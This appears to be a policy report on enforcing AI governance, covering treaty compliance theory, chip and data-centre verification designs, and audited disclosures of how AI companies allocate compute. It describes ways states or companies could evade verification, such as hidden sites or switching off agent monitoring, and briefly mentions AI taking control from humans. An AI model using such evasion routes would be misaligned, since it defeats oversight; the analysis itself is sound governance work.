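The assumption of a constant gain may be too optimistic for AI. If cheating speeds up AI research, each period of it could be worth more than the last. If the gain started at g = 3 and doubled every period, it would outweigh the later losses unless the response came within two periods. A cheat that gained a decisive lead before anyone responded might never suffer the loss. And if most of the gain comes from the finished model, the training run has to be detected before it ends, which for the 30,000-chip run described earlier means within a little over three months.

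### Help or punishment

Chayes and Chayes think that states seldom break treaties on purpose, and more often fail to comply because the wording is unclear, the government lacks the means, or the required changes take time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met their reporting duties. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend clearer rules, assistance and negotiation.

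They also doubt that a treaty needs perfect compliance. American police tolerate drivers who go somewhat over the speed limit, and governments similarly tolerate some treaty violations. When the Soviet Union built a radar station at Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from where a missile defence treaty allowed it, the United States protested for years and linked the matter to future agreements. But the United States stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the station. The violation was serious, but it did not threaten the central bargain that neither side would build a missile defence system.

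George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disagree, arguing in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance looks good because most treaties require little. Governments can choose treaties they will have no trouble keeping, just as a school orchestra that rehearses less can still avoid mistakes by choosing easier pieces. For example, SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty of the 1970s, let the two superpowers increase their total number of nuclear weapons by 50–70%.

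A deep treaty makes states depart far from what they would have done anyway. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. As the agreed reduction grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% reduction, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%.

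The history of trade agreements supports Downs and colleagues. As the rules became more demanding, governments strengthened enforcement, and the World Trade Organization now authorises retaliation unless all members object. The evidence from arms control is less clear. The treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts without strong enforcement provisions, but Downs and colleagues note that the Soviet system was collapsing, which makes it hard to say what would have happened without the treaties. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution also fits the explanation by Chayes and Chayes poorly, because its wording was clear, the parties had enough time, and countries with more political capacity did not comply better.

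Both sides cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers. For more than two decades, treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but inspectors could hardly check this and many captains ignored the limits. From 1978 new tankers had to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes credit better rule design. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The reform shortened T and raised l at the same time, so we cannot tell from it which change mattered more.

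If an AI law requires companies to publish safety policies they would have written anyway, a high compliance rate is little evidence that they would obey a limit on training. Among developers that break such a limit, a small one that miscounts its training compute may need clearer instructions, while a large one that expects billions of dollars from a forbidden training run probably needs to face a credible penalty.

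### Starting gently and escalating

A regulator often cannot tell at first whether a company misunderstood a rule or broke it deliberately. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose that the regulator find out by starting with persuasion. If the company does not correct the breach, the regulator moves to a warning, then to fines, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator becomes more lenient again. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom.

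Escalating enforcement reserves severe penalties for companies that have ignored milder ones. It works only if companies believe that the regulator would use the most severe ones. A government that relies on a frontier developer for its own defence or economy may find it hard to threaten that developer with closure.

Escalation also takes time. If a period is a month and each of four steps takes two months, the company faces no serious loss for eight months, which is too slow for the case in the first row of the table. A company could also break the rule, stop when it receives a warning and start again later, keeping the gains each time. Each step therefore needs a deadline, and repeated or dangerous breaches should start higher up the pyramid. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator can easily track each one's record.

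### When inspection reveals too much

Deep inspections could shorten T, but states may refuse them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that could arm secretly and a rival that wants to monitor it. The monitoring has to reveal enough for the rival to catch cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the state can safely accept.

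Coe and Vaynman prove that without this conflict, the two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat, because they could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The proof treats the direct cost of monitoring as negligible and allows for missed breaches but not false alarms, so it makes agreement look easier than it is.

Iraq shows how badly inspections can go wrong. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. The United States still believed that the programmes existed, and it invaded in 2003. Iraq's obstruction was not proof that the programmes were still running, although Iraq did plan to resume them once sanctions ended.

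The conflict is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Large data centres, like plants that produce nuclear material, are few and hard to disguise. Work on algorithms is easy to hide, and an inspector who reads the code to check it may learn how to copy it. Suppose the rivals from the earlier example need a 16% chance of discovery per period. Counting chips and measuring electricity gives 10%, and reading the training code gives 30%. If neither side will show its code, the chance stays at 10%, which is too low for an agreement.

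Technology that checks the code without showing it to the inspector could close this gap. In the strictest version that Baker and colleagues describe, a test would report only whether the party complied. If the result is unclear, the party could let the test disclose more, but even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm.

### Whether one country's restraint helps its rival

Competition gives developers a reason to stay outside a rule even if they fear the technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race in which several teams try to build a powerful AI system first and each chooses how careful to be. Caution slows a team down, and the winner's caution determines the chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Knowing more about each other's abilities can also increase it, because a team that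 knows it is slightly behind may take more risks to catch up. Verification is therefore also safer if it shows compliance without revealing progress.

Governments reason in much the same way. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that lawmakers in the United States and China seemed to be retreating from ambitious rules for fear of falling behind each other. Several writers have since argued that the United States could slow down without an agreement, which they call pacing, and still not fall behind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to learn from through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine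 times as much AI compute as China. Parrack also considers how this advantage could fail, for example if export controls stopped working or China pooled its compute and the United States could not.

The size of today's gap does not settle the question. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the progress that China makes on its own from the progress it takes from the United States. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose China now advances as fast as the United States, a share h of its progress is homegrown, and the rest shrinks in proportion when the United States slows to a fraction s of its former speed. China then advances at h + (1 − h)s, and each month the gap closes by

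h(1 − s)

months of progress at the old speed. If the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed, China catches up in 12 months if all its progress is homegrown, and in 24 if half of it is. If the United States also stopped all copying in the second case, both countries would advance at half speed and the gap would not close at all.

This calculation may overstate the case for slowing down, because China could keep learning from existing American models. It still suggests that measures against copying and chip smuggling should come before a slowdown, or at least with it. Anthropic argues that such measures could secure a lead of 12–24 months, which would also help efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts. However, a lead in models may matter less to China than to American companies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*,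 China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind and hopes to win by putting AI into robots, drones and other applications sooner.

### Responding to ambiguous findings

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence that escalate much like the regulator's pyramid. A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle requests for clarification. A focused investigation could sample more chips, documents or staff at the suspicious site. Such investigations would cost too much to run everywhere, and their inconvenience gives parties a reason to keep their records in order. A temporary pause would have a high economic cost, and it would stop a violation on declared chips but not one at a hidden site.

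The alternative is to impose a penalty automatically whenever a check raises an alarm. Suppose an inspector makes 1,000 checks, 50 of them on parties that are cheating. The check raises an alarm for 80% of cheats and 10% of compliant parties, which makes 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A follow-up investigation then confirms 90% of the correct alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

| | Automatic penalty | Penalty only after follow-up |
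|---|---|---|
| Cheats penalised, out of 50 | 40 | 36 |
| Compliant parties penalised, out of 950 | 95 | About 10 |
| Chance of a penalty if cheating | 80% | 72% |
| Chance of a penalty if complying | 10% | 1% |
| Extra risk of a penalty from cheating | 70 percentage points | 71 percentage points |

The graduated response deters slightly better even though it punishes fewer cheats, because a party that complies can be much more confident of avoiding a penalty. The difference is larger if the penalty is ending the agreement. If two states both comply and check each other once a month, the agreement has an 8% chance of surviving the first year with automatic penalties and a 79% chance with follow-up.

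These results depend on the follow-up check producing new evidence. If the same unusual workload causes errors in both checks, the second will rule out far fewer false alarms. Smaller penalties cannot replace the follow-up, because halving every penalty also halves the deterrent. However, Baker and colleagues see a use for partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, against a party that tries to build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

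A graduated response has two weaknesses. The first is delay, because the follow-up counts towards T. If a response must come within five months and the first check takes three, the investigation has to finish in two. The second is that governments may hesitate and never impose the penalty, a problem that automatic penalties avoid. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government usually hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

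An agreement could combine the two by making the procedure automatic and basing the penalty on the evidence. Any alarm would start an investigation with a fixed deadline, and neither side could block it. The World Trade Organization made a similar change when it set time limits for its dispute panels and ended each party's power to veto their findings. But its panels can take up to 18 months, far too slow for a training run that takes three months.

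## Design studies: monitoring AI chips and data centres under a treaty

A treaty that limits AI training would need checks that find a breach within weeks, and most of those checks are still only proposals. Several research groups have designed ways for rival states, usually the United States and China, to monitor each other's AI work without revealing secrets. The designs start from chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, states can already check, or soon could, how much compute a party has and how it divides that compute between training models and running them (inference). They could also check where the chips are, where training data came from, and whether the party ran required safety tests.

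### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues distinguish between declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, the Verifier has to confirm that models and outputs came from the code and data the other state reported, and that these meet the treaty's requirements. For undeclared uses, the Verifier has to account for the chip-hours in known data centres and rule out hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

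Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. It reports 190 million chip-hours of permitted work and says the chips were otherwise idle. The remaining 26 million are too few for the 10²⁶-operation training run described earlier, which takes about 69 million. But if false reports could hide another 20% of the total, or 43 million chip-hours, the state would have just enough. A hidden site with 30,000 chips could do the whole run without affecting the declared figures.

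In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe how one party, the Prover, can let a rival, the Verifier, check its declared work without seeing the code and data. When a workload runs, trusted hardware computes a hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. The Verifier receives the hash but can't reconstruct the data from it. Later the Verifier picks some workloads to check, and the Prover loads the original data into a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. If the data produce the same hash, they are the data the Prover committed to. The Verifier's tests then run there, and only the results leave the data centre.

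### Six layers of monitoring

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers. The table compares them, with intrusiveness judged by what each would expose.

| Layer | What it observes | What states need to build | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Code, data and models on the chip | Vetted chip designs, and replacements for insecure chips | High, unless software confines the results | Basic versions on sale, treaty-grade versions years away |
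| Network taps | Data moving between chips or out of the building | Taps and small trusted clusters for analysis | High, unless only hashes leave the site | Early pilots |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Sensors, secure enclosures and trusted clusters | Low for power readings, higher for re-running work | Sensors exist, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff know | Safe reporting channels | Moderate | Little preparation needed |
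| Interviews | Staff accounts and their inconsistencies | Trained interviewers with a right of access | High for the people questioned | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Sites, purchases, communications | Mostly existing agencies | High, and without consent | In use |

Chip features could leave the smallest margin of error because they record work on the chip that does it. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software can log traces of the chip's activity for confidential analysis. The main obstacle is trust in the supplier. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a state could not rule out a hidden weakness in chips that its rival's companies designed. Samar Ansari adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the confidential computing on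 Nvidia's H100 covers single chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

Network taps avoid part of this problem because states can add them to existing chips and build them from simpler components. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting taps on every wire between a data centre and the outside world to hash all the data that pass. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. A separate gateway device removes hidden signals that a check of hashed data would miss. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a similar system that records everything and checks random samples. Processors from different supply chains would compute each hash separately, so neither state would have to trust the other's chips. The strongest taps, which would sit closer to the AI chips, need redesigned hardware.

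Checking a random sample of records can work because a large violation leaves many false ones. If auditors check one record in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of checking at least one false record when there are 1,000 of them, and a chance of over 99% when there are 5,000. But honest records can also fail a check, for example because of a hardware fault. Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of workloads a day. At three million a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce about 1,100 false alarms a year. Cankaya therefore wants engineers to identify the typical errors before a treaty starts, and wants both sides to agree on how to investigate each anomaly and attribute it to a fault or to cheating.

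Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electricity use, and the Verifier uses the readings to estimate how much work the chips did in total. The Verifier also re-runs a sample of the declared work on a small secured cluster to check that it was real and took as many chip-hours as reported. If the declared work accounts for only half of the estimated total, the Prover has to explain the rest. Power readings reveal few secrets, but Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Ansari also notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Software that also used network and chip data identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to deceive it.

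Staff may know about violations that no instrument would reveal, including hidden sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests attracting whistleblowers with money, anonymous channels and legal protection. It cites a US programme against securities fraud that pays 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In one 2016 case, three people's reports led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards. A state breaking a treaty might stop its employees from contacting the other side, so the paper also suggests regular in-person interviews. Better lie detection would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

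Intelligence agencies can monitor a rival state's computing infrastructure without its permission. Satellites can show cooling equipment and heat, and customs, banking and electricity records can point to unexplained computing capacity. These methods give a broad picture of the infrastructure, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they could reliably provide details of every computation. Other countries may also be unable to confirm an agency's claims.

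Baker and colleagues intend each complete layer to be able to verify compliance alone, with additional layers as backup. If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, one violation in eight would escape all three. But some failures are related, because neither taps nor power meters can monitor a building where nobody has installed them. Finding hidden sites therefore depends mostly on intelligence, staff and records of chip supply.

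### Inspectors in place of missing technology

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate that the vast majority of the approaches they describe need years of research before they are ready, but they argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips that prove their own location would require less access, but they need better protection against tampering.

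Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find and a developer can spread training across many of them. Tracking still requires a reliable count of the chips that left the factories before monitoring began.

Inspectors can also limit how chips communicate, since knowing where the chips are does not show what they are doing. They could, for example, let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. That leaves enough capacity for inference, which sends out mainly text, but training across many groups requires them to share large updates to the model. A full update for a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about a million megabytes. Sending it through a connection limited to one megabyte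 a second would take more than 11 days, while the same connection could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text every second.

This scheme is attractive to rivals because inspectors need access to the building but not to any code. Its weakness is that researchers keep finding training methods that need less communication. An update 100 times smaller would take less than three hours to send.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by the access they require:

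- Five need little or no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- Three are inspections, of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- Two depend on special chips that disclose their location or flag unauthorised use.

They expect that data centre inspections could detect forbidden training only if the chips kept activity logs. Inspections can therefore substitute for technology that locates chips more easily than for technology that checks workloads. Inspectors could instead interview developers and review training records and code, but that would expose the secrets that the hashes and the neutral data centre are meant to protect.

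Ansari assessed 20 hardware-level mechanisms, six of them for verification, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection is the only one of the six rated "currently deployable". Ansari also says that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring, so a violation that starts and ends between two visits could go undetected.

### How long the technology would take, and what it would cost

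The studies agree that no single method is enough and that work has to start well before a treaty takes effect. They differ on how soon strong verification is possible, partly because their designs rely on different hardware.

Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties might have to cover that work in detail. Under these assumptions, states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but they probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification of AI-enabled weapons would remain limited even then.

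Ansari is more worried about time, because the mechanisms that a treaty needs most, such as chips that count their own operations, are the least mature. States can require such features only while a few companies make almost all advanced chips, and that may change before the features are ready. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, largely because they rely on devices outside the chip, which can be made without the most advanced factories.

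| Method | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Retrofitted network taps | Weeks or months to deploy, as a target | Cankaya |
| Devices outside the chip | As little as several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor added beside each chip | Less than two years to design and test one version, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
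| Chips that count their own operations | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to become widespread | Ansari |

The shortest and longest times in the table are for different levels of protection, so they do not contradict each other. A camera shows whether a chip left the building, while an operation counter measures how much work the chip did.

Cost figures are scarcer. Cankaya believes that governments and companies will accept monitoring hardware only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet built the full system at scale to test these targets. Harack and colleagues leave the cost of their network-based scheme open. Ansari does not give the number of inspectors or the price of operation counters, but estimates that one counter design would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. In Ansari's ratings, the only verification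 tool with a dollar figure is chip location checks, at less than $1 million over several years.

### From 50 data centres to more than a thousand

A treaty's cost depends heavily on the smallest data centre it covers. Baker and colleagues exempt smaller users, but Harack and colleagues would include small data centres because they assume a cheater could split training across many sites. Scher and Thiergart give a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that might need monitoring. Seven such sites could together complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in 83 days if they lost no efficiency by working together.

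*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts regularly revise a limit on operations to keep it from becoming outdated. They could lower it whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Each reduction would bring smaller sites into the treaty.

The next table illustrates the effect, using the same chips as the earlier examples. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds every year. The 50th-largest data centre has 32,000 chips, and size is inversely proportional to rank, so the 150th has a third as many. Each site needs ten inspectors at $200,000 a year. Each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and monitoring devices add 1% to that. The 1% is Cankaya's more ambitious target, and all the other figures are assumptions.

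| Year | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 90-day run | Data centres at least that large | Inspectors, per year | Devices, total installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 50 | $0.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 150 | $0.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 450 | $0.9 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1,350 | $2.7 billion | $5.0 billion |

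In three years, the number of sites grows 27-fold but the number of chips by only about 70%, because small sites hold few chips each. The cost of inspectors depends on the number of sites, and the cost of devices on the number of chips. Inspectors are therefore a cheap way to monitor the 50 largest data centres at first, but a treaty that covers much smaller ones will probably need automated monitoring. If the devices cost 10% of the hardware instead of 1%, their total cost over the same period would rise from $29 billion to $50 billion. The table leaves out new data centres, which would raise the cost of both inspectors and devices.

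States could also reduce what has to be monitored. They could concentrate chips at fewer sites, although this might make those sites more tempting military targets. Monitoring could focus on chip factories, since Ansari counts fewer than two dozen that made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. A treaty could also exempt weaker hardware. Harack and colleagues expect this to make an agreement much easier to implement, but it would leave a significant share of AI work without rules, at least at first. The best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

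The widest proposal is Plan A, the recommended scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan needs declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of global AI compute. The remaining 1% could still matter. If the world had 12 million chips like those in the table, 1% would be 120,000 chips, enough for a single party to finish the 10²⁶-operation run in 24 days.

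### Checking only inference, or training as well

Some designs would use inference-only verification, which lets monitored chips run approved models and confirms only that nobody uses the chips for training. This is simpler because inference needs little communication between groups of chips, so inspectors can restrict that communication without reading any code. Auditors can also re-run a single answer from its inputs with little compute, whereas each step of a training run depends on the steps before it. Inference-only verification might be enough for a treaty that pauses large training runs.

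Critics doubt that a treaty can rely on the distinction between training and inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes of inference-only verification would probably be ineffective, but that stronger versions are probably feasible at short notice. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that developers may use additional inference to serve customers or in training models internally. A check that treats all inference as harmless would miss the inference used in training.

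Cankaya objects to relying on totals of any kind. Verifiers who know only how a state divides its compute between training and inference can infer little about whether it runs only approved models or uses them for forbidden purposes, such as covert influence campaigns. Cankaya would therefore collect enough evidence to identify every workload. The system could then support many possible rules, but it would also have to record the most sensitive data at the site, even if those data never leave.

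*Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* proposes verifying training directly, through a cryptographic proof that a developer followed a declared training procedure, without revealing the model or the data. It aims for overhead below 10%, because doubling the cost of a frontier training run would be unaffordable. Earlier systems of this type covered only inference or light adjustments to existing models, and worked on models of up to about 13 billion parameters. The paper argues that such a tool has to exist before negotiations begin, because states are unlikely to make commitments they cannot yet verify.

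Training in several data centres at once is harder to verify. A reader of Cankaya's draft suggested that the hash of data leaving one monitored site would have to match the hash of data entering another. Otherwise the data could be going to an unmonitored site. With this check, verification at each site would depend on accurate monitoring at the others.

Another argument for checking inference is that it can make models more capable without further training. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in one system may require only 10²⁴ in another that uses much more computation on each answer. That reduction is larger than the one shown in the table above for three years of more efficient training. Of 20 mechanisms for governing inference, 15 already have technical components in commercial use, but Ansari considers none adequate against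 a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

Whether to verify only inference or training as well depends on what the treaty permits. For a short pause, inference-only checks are easier to introduce and expose less information. A lasting agreement that lets companies train under safety rules has to verify training too, because companies could otherwise use an approved training run as cover for a forbidden one.

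### Abuse of monitoring and the proposed safeguards

Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring could concentrate power in the hands of those who run it. For example, a government could use records of chips to suppress research it dislikes, and large companies could influence the rules to keep competitors from getting compute.

The danger is greatest when a monitoring tool can also shut chips down. In some designs, a chip slows or stops unless an authority regularly renews its licence. Ansari notes that this would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over computing in importing countries. Many governments would find that unacceptable. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants but cannot switch them off remotely.

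One proposed safeguard is to require several governments to approve any shutdown. If every government must agree, one that broke the treaty can block its own shutdown, but if a majority is enough, a group of allies could impose one on a rival that complied. Ansari found no detailed design that resolves this. Keeping monitoring separate from enforcement would avoid the problem but slow responses.

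Other safeguards limit what the monitors learn. Besides exempting smaller users, Baker and colleagues would use technology that protects confidential data and vet taps and sensors extensively. In Cankaya's design, the Prover receives a copy of everything that leaves the network taps, so it could detect attempts to smuggle out secrets. Inspection teams would include people from different backgrounds who watch each other. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from advanced military equipment, so that inspectors see less by accident.

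Friedman replies that no such system removes the need for trust. The parties would still have to trust the initial declaration of how much compute exists, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Separate supply chains and copied data reduce some of these risks, but they can't correct an initial declaration that left out 50,000 chips.

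### What only a working system could show

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that states could evade the chip-based and external devices until research makes substantial progress. Researchers can analyse only the attacks that somebody has thought of, and a state could rehearse new ones in secret on a copy of the equipment. Cankaya acknowledges this risk but argues that, to stay hidden, a state would have to defeat every layer of verification at once each time it cheated.

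That argument depends on what happens after a mismatch. If the accused state can plausibly blame a software error, being caught once does it little harm. One reader of Cankaya's draft doubted that engineers could build anything to solve this problem. A design on paper cannot show whether they could, because the rate of innocent errors depends on how real machines behave over months of use.

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. These tests can expose flaws before any state relies on the design, but they are weaker evidence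 that it is secure, because a test team has less time and money than a government that wants to cheat.

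## Design studies: auditing how AI companies divide their computing power

A government that regulates its own companies can demand records and send in auditors, so it depends less on special hardware than a state monitoring a rival. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, proposed that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses, and that outside auditors check the figures. The project calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). A government, or the companies themselves, could then limit the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable.

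In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any rule meant to slow AI development needs verified reports of how companies divide their compute, because a company can use unwatched chips to evade the rule. For example, a company required to monitor its AI agents could do so on most machines and switch the monitoring off on the rest. The auditor therefore has to check both declared and undeclared compute, as under a treaty.

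Lifland wants to slow research as well as large training runs. A company that postpones training but keeps improving its algorithms builds up a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements. These could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, or a competitor could steal them in the meantime.

### From workload logs to published totals

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, divide the process into logging, classification, disclosure and verification. The company first logs every workload, recording its chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs include the code and datasets. Entries for running a model include the model's name, the number of tokens and usually the transcript, unless the customer's terms forbid keeping it.

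The entries also link to each other, so an auditor can trace research that began as ordinary use of a model. For example, if an employee asks an AI agent to start an experiment, the entries for the agent and the experiment are linked in both directions.

Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100, and classifies each workload using both AI and human judgement. Work counts towards capabilities if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare machines or new racks not yet in service.

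The table shows Dean and Larsen's example of a company's disclosure before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research. The figures are illustrative.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
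| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Total that counts towards capabilities | 66% | 20% |

The capabilities total falls by about 70%, but the company does not have to switch anything off. Most of the compute goes to customers, who receive about two and a half times as much as before. If there is enough demand, the company earns money from chips it would otherwise have used for research, so slowing down this way is cheaper than leaving them idle.

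The company would publish a report perhaps every two weeks, giving its method, its conversion rates between chips, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error. The report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a company disguised capabilities research using 1% of its total compute as part of the 11% for other research, the sample would have a 94% chance of including some of it. If readers recognised a disguised project only half the time, because the company wrote the description, the chance of discovery would fall to 75%. The sample would probably reveal less about research disguised as customer traffic, which is a much larger category.

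Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports in places where false statements have legal consequences, starting with the safety framework that California's 2025 law already requires and later moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. Legal liability would give a chief executive and board a strong reason to check the figures before an outside auditor sees them, though executives might still lie and employees might deceive management.

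### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic process is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company that wants to keep its pace would be under great pressure to distort its figures. They list seven weaknesses, five in logging and two in the step that weights and classifies the entries. These would let a company leave work out of the log or record it wrongly, use compute that belongs to someone else, or label capabilities research as something harmless. They worry especially about outside compute and mislabelling, because neither requires an outright lie. Staff who have to meet a target may decide every doubtful case in the company's favour. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state that the company has not used outside compute or mislabelled its research.

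They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under this pressure. That figure is a judgement about how well stronger audits would work, not a trial result. In August, Lifland and colleagues had listed several tools for such audits. Auditors could interview staff, work inside the company with the access of a privileged employee, or install network taps. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs could confirm what a chip ran, and a company would probably have to tamper physically with its own data centres to defeat them.

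Dean and Larsen's headline statement of the figure could mean either six percentage points of the company's total compute or 6% of the research share that the company reports. The first seems more likely, because the disclosures divide up total compute and the errors consist of compute that is missing or in the wrong category. The second would be a remarkably small error for a system that relies on human judgement about the purpose of research. The next table shows how much research compute a company could actually be using if it reported a share exactly at the cap.

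| Cap and reported share | True share if the error is six points | Excess over the cap | True share if the error is 6% of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% | 21.2% |
| 15% | 21% | 40% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 16% | 60% | 10.6% |
| 5% | 11% | 120% | 5.3% |

If the true share is at most 15.9% under a 15% cap, a regulator can treat the cap as a firm limit. To ensure that no company exceeded 15%, the regulator could set the limit for reported compute at about 14.2%, which would barely affect honest companies.

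An error of six points is much harder to handle. A company that used all of the slack would have 40% more compute for research than an honest competitor, although both reported 15%. To rule this out, the regulator would have to set the reporting limit at 9%, which would take away two fifths of the research compute that the law meant to allow. Alternatively, it could accept reports of 15% and look for other evidence, such as internal documents or a whistleblower, before imposing a penalty. The same error matters more under a tighter cap, so a 5% cap requires more accurate audits than a 20% cap.

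Even with this error, most of the slowdown would remain, since 21% is less than a third of the 66% in the example. But a cap on shares of computing power would be a poor way to enforce a ban on particular training runs. For a company with a million chips like those in the earlier examples, six percentage points is 60,000 chips, enough to finish a 10²⁶-operation training run in about seven weeks.

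### How much time a cap might buy

In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control from humans, and that governments should therefore use it to agree on something more durable. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

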